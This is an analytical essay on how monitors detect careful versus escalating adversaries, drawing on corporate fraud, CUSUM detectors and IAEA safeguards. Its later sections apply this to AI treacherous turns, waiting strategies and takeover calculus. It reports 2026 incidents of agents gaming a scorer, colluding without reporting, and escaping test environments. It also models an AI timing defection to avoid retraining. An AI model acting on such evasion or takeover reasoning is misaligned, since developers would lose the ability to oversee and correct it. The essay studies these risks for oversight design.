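If half of 100 adversaries escalate, and investigators catch 90 percent of the escalators and 30 percent of the others, they will catch 45 escalators and 15 others. Escalators then make up 75 percent of the known cases but only 50 percent of adversaries. Of the 40 adversaries they miss, 35 never escalated.

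To estimate the true share of adversaries who escalate, the investigators would need to know how much likelier they are to catch an escalator than a non-escalator. Here they are three times as likely, which turns even odds among all adversaries into 3 to 1 in the files. If they were nine times as likely, the same files would imply that only 25 percent of adversaries escalate. If escalators were instead three times harder to catch, perhaps because they gain control over the books as they go, the share would be 90 percent.

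### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

To estimate how many cases go undetected, researchers need a group of suspects who suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the former clients of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US auditing firms until it collapsed after the scandal at the energy company Enron in late 2001. About a fifth of large public companies had been Andersen clients. They all had to find new auditors, and those auditors, as well as journalists and investors, had strong reason to look hard for old problems.

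The study compared 353 of these companies with 2,404 other large US companies. It counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then the share of fraud that normally comes to light is the rate of exposed fraud in the other companies divided by the rate among the former clients.

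For example, the study's figures imply that about 51 of Andersen's former clients (14 percent) had to correct their published accounts for reasons other than clerical errors, compared with 117 of the other companies (5 percent). This suggests that only about a third of such problems normally come to light. The same comparison gives 29 percent for frauds that auditors exposed, 47 percent for securities fraud in general, and 52 percent for cases in which the US markets regulator took action.

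Dyck and colleagues put most weight on the two measures that new auditors were most likely to affect. Together, these give an estimate that 33 percent of frauds come to light, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large US public companies are committing a securities fraud that later comes to light. If these are a third of all the large public companies committing securities fraud, the total is about 10 percent.

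The frauds are alleged, since companies usually settle before a court rules on whether anyone meant to deceive. Some of the numbers are also small. The estimate for frauds that auditors exposed rests on 21 cases, of which only about 7 were at former Andersen clients. But the main known biases lead to an underestimate of the share of frauds that stay hidden, because the new auditors probably missed some frauds and other companies also faced more scrutiny after Enron.

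The evidence does not suggest that Andersen, as a bad auditor, attracted bad clients. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that its clients had been more prone to fraud from 1998 to 2000, and no significant difference between the groups from 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded. The later period also helps to answer the objection that scrutiny only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, because the former clients should then have had fewer discoveries later on. This check is weak for securities fraud, where 53 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

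Most corporate fraud probably goes undetected, but that doesn't mean most fraudsters are careful. Some undetected fraudsters may have escalated and been lucky, or had nobody watching them. Under normal scrutiny, 29 percent of securities fraud came to light at smaller companies, compared with 47 percent at large ones. Dyck and colleagues think this is because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. A reckless fraud at a small company could therefore outlast a cautious one at a large company.

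An employer could run a better version of this experiment by choosing staff at random and auditing everything they do. Suppose routine checks find one thief per thousand clerks, and full audits of a random thousand find three. Routine checks then catch about a third of thieves, and because the audited clerks were chosen at random, nobody has to assume that the two groups were alike. The audits would also show whether the thieves whom routine checks miss had been escalating. Three thieves are too few to draw conclusions from, so the employer would need to repeat the audits for years or pool results with other companies.

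### What restraint costs

A careful adversary gives something up by taking less. CUSUM, the detector that keeps a running total of unusual behaviour, makes it possible to say roughly how much. The table uses the version described earlier, which raises a false alarm about once every 465 honest readings, and measures thefts in standard deviations of the clerk's honest withdrawals:

| Excess per withdrawal | Average withdrawals before an alarm | Average total taken |
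|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 35 |

If the standard deviation is 10 dollars, a clerk who steals 20 dollars each time takes about 80 dollars before the alarm goes off. A clerk who steals 2.50 dollars each time takes about 350 dollars, more than four times as much, but needs 139 withdrawals to do it.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an alarm costs her. If an alarm cost nothing and she could start again somewhere else, she would make far more by stealing 20 dollars at a time, for a total of 2,780 dollars over 139 withdrawals. Once each alarm costs her more than about 72 dollars, the careful approach pays better. But above about 350 dollars per alarm, even the careful approach loses money on average, and a job is worth much more than that.

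This is less reassuring than it would be if every alarm led to discovery. An honest clerk also sets off an alarm every 465 withdrawals, and the careful thief does so only about three times as often. An owner who has seen dozens of false alarms may accept her explanation and let her carry on. He may be much more suspicious of the clerk who steals 20 dollars a time, whose alarms come more than a hundred times as often as an honest clerk's.

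Making the thefts smaller doesn't keep raising the total. By a standard approximation, steady small thefts never bring in much more than 400 dollars on average before the first alarm, because ordinary variation would eventually set one off even without any theft. If the owner investigates every alarm thoroughly, a careful thief can expect to take roughly that much at most.

He can also look for smaller thefts. The same approximation suggests that a CUSUM designed to detect an excess of 0.25, with the same rate of false alarms, would cut the careful clerk's total from about 350 dollars to 200. It would react more slowly to the greedier clerk, whose total would rise from 80 dollars to about 150. Running both versions would limit both kinds of theft but cause more false alarms.

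If the owner can recognise a $2.50 shortfall as theft, random audits also work against the careful clerk, because she has to steal so often.

None of these changes helps much against someone who takes 5,000 dollars at once and leaves. The alarm comes immediately, but she already has the money. A monitor has to plan for sudden theft as well as gradual theft.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. For decades, its inspectors have planned for both abrupt diversion, in which a country removes enough material for a bomb at once, and protracted diversion, in which it removes a little at a time over many months.

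The agency has a separate goal for each problem. According to FDD (2017), a US think tank, the agency's quantity goal is to establish that no significant amount has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal requires inspections during the year to establish that nobody has made an abrupt diversion. In practice, the agency gives more weight to the quantity goal.

The timeliness goal, according to guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is to detect a diversion in about the time it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. A later alarm might identify the culprit but would come too late to stop it. The guidance allows slower detection in countries where the agency has found no undeclared material or activities. This saves effort, but it also lets a patient country gain time for a later diversion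 through years of good behaviour, much as a bust-out borrower gains higher credit limits.

Protracted diversion is hard to detect because nobody can measure a large plant's material exactly. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the error in the annual balance has a standard deviation of 40 kilograms. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough that the possibility of a bomb can't be ruled out. A loss of that size would be a fifth of a standard deviation, so the annual accounts would almost certainly look normal.

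Unlike the clerk, a country that wants one bomb needs a fixed amount of nuclear material. It has no reason to escalate once it is removing material fast enough, or to continue once it has enough. Waiting for it to overreach would not work, so inspectors also use cameras and seals, which can reveal a removal too small to show up in the accounts.

A careful adversary can also act where the monitor isn't looking. In the 1990s the IAEA found undeclared nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations in some countries. It then began to consider each country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of concentrating on declared plants. The agency expects better detection to deter more countries, but in its glossary it describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

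### When waiting pays

An adversary can also do nothing at all until it is ready for one large act. Let $V$ be what it could take now, $g$ the factor by which that prize grows in one period, and $s$ the chance that it will still be in a position to act at the end of the period. Acting now brings in $V$. Waiting one period brings in $sgV$ on average, so waiting pays when

$$sg > 1$$

If the prize doubles each period, the adversary should wait as long as its risk of losing its chance in that period is below 50 percent. If the prize grows by 10 percent, the risk must be below about 9 percent. The adversary could lose its chance by being discovered, but also by being replaced or retrained by someone who suspects nothing.

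The bust-out borrower's credit limit rose by a fixed sum each month, so its growth factor shrank until waiting was no longer worth the risk. When the growth factor stays the same, an adversary following the rule never reaches a point where it should stop waiting. Suppose 1,000 adversaries each have a prize that doubles every period and face a 40 percent risk each period of losing their chance. After ten periods, only about six remain, each with a prize 1,024 times the original. Waiting therefore raises the average prize to about six times the original, even though nearly all the adversaries get nothing.

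If most of the other 994 lost their positions through routine replacement, their records would look perfectly honest. A monitor could therefore have hundreds of hostile adversaries pass through without an incident, and then suffer an enormous one.

Real adversaries may be less patient than this. Someone who would be happy with a million dollars may not risk it for two million, and a thief who needs the money this month can't wait. But waiting may make an act more likely to succeed as well as more valuable. If waiting raises the chance of success from 10 percent to 40 percent, that counts as a growth factor of 4, and it is worth waiting unless the risk of losing the opportunity exceeds 75 percent.

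Under this rule, a monitor can make waiting less attractive by slowing the growth of the prize, as staged access does, or by replacing everyone regularly, whether or not they look suspicious. But an adversary who knows that regular replacement is coming has a reason to act now, just as people in Effron's experiments cheated more when they knew they were on their last chance. An early act is good for the monitor if the adversary can still take very little, but terrible if it already has access to everything, so a monitor should start replacing people before anyone has built up much access.

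### Many copies

Large numbers make restraint harder to maintain. Suppose 1,200 AI agents are all trying to avoid notice, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of making a visible slip. The chance that at least one slips is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

A developer that runs thousands of agents could see a slip even if each agent is very careful, because every agent is another chance for one. A group of human conspirators has the same problem, which is one reason to keep a conspiracy small.

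But copies of one model are not independent in the way that 1,200 people are, because they have the same habits and may all avoid the same mistake. If either all of them slip or none do, the chance of any slip is only 0.1 percent. Real agents probably fall between this case and full independence, since the same model can behave differently between attempts. Agents that communicate can also warn each other about mistakes as easily as they can share discoveries.

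A slip is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI let its test continue after a correct alarm in June. If staff notice and follow up only one slip in ten, the 70 percent falls to about 11 percent.

A large group of agents should also be easier to catch because any one of them could report the others. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main message board had independently had a 0.2 percent chance of telling a human what was going on, the chance of at least one report would have been 91 percent. METR found none. That suggests each agent's chance of reporting was below 0.2 percent, or that the agents discouraged each other from reporting. A developer can't assume that a large group of agents will contain a whistleblower.

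### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

AI researchers were arguing about careful adversaries well before these incidents. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is too strong to stop. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons an AI might do this without any change in its values. A weak AI gets more by cooperating than by using force, and appearing friendly gives its developers less reason to shut it down or retrain it. Neither reason applies once the AI is strong enough.

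An AI like this would be the hardest case for a monitor that relies on overreach. It would commit no small early thefts for a look-back review to find, so its developers might see nothing wrong until it was too late. Its good behaviour would also make them more willing to give it access.

In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests looking for such turns in weaker AIs and testing whether they depend on the relationship between an AI and its creators.

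In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, Goertzel went further and argued that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them. Human values are complicated, and an AI that only pretended to hold them would have to work out what a decent person would do in every situation while also pursuing its real aims. He compared this to maintaining a web of lies, and pointed out that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it.

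Others have turned this into the "sordid stumble", the prediction that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it becomes good enough at deception to hide them, because its first attempts to lie will be clumsy. Goertzel argued something slightly different, that an AI raised well would probably have good values. The sordid stumble is about an AI that has bad values, so it could hold even if Goertzel was wrong.

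Goertzel also attached conditions to his argument. People must teach the AI human values consistently and thoroughly, through real interactions, and it must have little computing power beyond what it needs for its tasks. OpenAI's agents don't meet the first condition very well, because their training sometimes rewarded them for cheating. He also expected pure reinforcement learning to be too inefficient to produce AI that could learn human values, but reinforcement learning is now an important part of how developers train models. The 2026 incidents therefore make his argument less relevant to the AI systems companies are building, but they don't refute it.

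Stuart Armstrong and Michaël Trazzi gave a counterexample to the sordid stumble, in which an AI learns to manipulate people without ever telling a clumsy lie. A company trains an AI to choose news stories for billions of users and rewards it when users label the stories unbiased. The AI learns which users are easy to please. It then learns that certain stories change what people believe, and gradually steers other users towards beliefs that make them easy to please as well. It gets better at what the company rewards without ever deciding to start deceiving anyone.

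This is a good reply to the idea that deception must begin with an obvious failure. But Armstrong and Trazzi's AI also acts early, influencing users from the start and more strongly over time. The company misses this because it judges the AI by labels from the same users the AI is influencing. Similarly, a monitor that keeps updating its baseline comes to treat growing thefts as normal. If the company also asked people who had never used the service to label the same stories, it might notice the two sets of labels diverging.

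Which outcome is more likely depends partly on what AI systems learn first. As *Treacherous Turn* points out, many tasks reward an AI for general capability, while few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human. An AI could therefore become good at deception before it has good values. It could also attempt a deception before it is good enough to get away with it, in which case its developers would see the failed attempt.

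If developers respond to a stumble by training the model against a monitor, the model can learn to conceal its misconduct instead of stopping it. The developers would then see fewer stumbles without being any safer.

### Would an AI have a reason to wait?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks people often move too quickly from "power would be useful to this AI" to "this AI will try to seize power". An employee would benefit from having her company's money, but that alone doesn't make her hack the payment system. She also considers her chance of success, what would happen if she failed, whether she objects to stealing, and how good her life is already.

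His framework is easy to put into numbers if we leave out any objection the AI might have to the methods it would use. Let $W$ be the value of success to an AI, $F$ the value of failure, $A$ the value of its best acceptable alternative and $p$ its chance of success. It should break the rules when

$$pW + (1-p)F > A$$

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0, and doing its job 60. It should cooperate if its chance of success is below 60 percent. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because its developers would retrain it to pursue the opposite aims, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

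This formula produces a treacherous turn without assuming that the AI is especially cunning. As the AI becomes more capable, its chance of success might rise from 10 percent to 90 percent. It will then cooperate for a long time and abruptly stop, although its values never changed. The same formula implies that developers can prevent the turn by lowering the chance of success, making the alternative more attractive, or training the AI to care less about what it would gain. Carlsmith thinks AI safety research has focused too much on extreme solutions, such as an AI that people could trust with unlimited power. He points out that societies both make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

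These safeguards fail if an AI becomes so powerful that it can take over easily and in many ways. Failure is then so unlikely that it hardly affects the AI's decision, and an AI that objects to one method can choose another. In the example, any AI that values success even slightly above 60 would go ahead. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that a single AI could gain this kind of advantage, but far from certain, because other powerful AI systems would exist by then, some of them helping with security. He is more worried that humanity will come to depend on many AI systems all choosing not to seize power.

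Waiting also requires an AI to care about the future and stick to a plan. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to steal any. Many of the agents in the July test ran for only a few days, so an agent that cared only about its own score had little reason to hold back for a larger gain later. An agent that cared about what its successors could achieve might have had a reason to wait. Some agents did make sacrifices for the group, so short-lived agents might still take part in a longer plan.

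An AI can misjudge its chances as well. It can't easily find out whether a takeover would work without trying something that its developers might notice. An AI that is too optimistic will turn against its developers too early and fail, which would be overreach, while one that is too pessimistic may never turn against them. OpenAI's agents were too pessimistic about the scorer, but that is only weak evidence about how a more capable AI would judge its developers.

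### Whether there will be another warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, fears that the attack on Hugging Face could be the last clear warning before something much worse. She argues that the agents could easily have tried harder to hide from people, and some of the methods they studied for fooling the scorer would also have changed records that people read. In late August 2026, she expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to start and sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks such an operation could bring newer models under its influence and eventually take control of the company.

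Cotra predicts what agents will be able to do, but it is less clear that they will want to do it. The July agents broke rules mainly to pass a test, which doesn't obviously require a permanent hidden operation. Cotra answers that the incident was already a huge jump from the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, when single agents typically edited a test or looked up an answer. She argues that one more jump in ambition and cooperation might be enough. This extrapolates from a single jump, but waiting for a second one to confirm the trend would mean accepting the risk she describes.

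Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to keep them there.

If the incidents stopped, it would be hard to know why. Suppose a developer thinks its new model is equally likely to be honest, a careless adversary, or a careful adversary. It puts the chance of a visible incident within a year at 90 percent for a careless adversary, 30 percent for a careful one, and zero for an honest model. After a quiet year, the chance that the model is honest rises from 33 to 56 percent, and the chance that it is a careless adversary falls to 6 percent. But the chance that it is a careful adversary rises from 33 to 39 percent, because a quiet year is much more likely with a careful adversary than with a careless one.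 A second quiet year would only bring that chance back to 33 percent.
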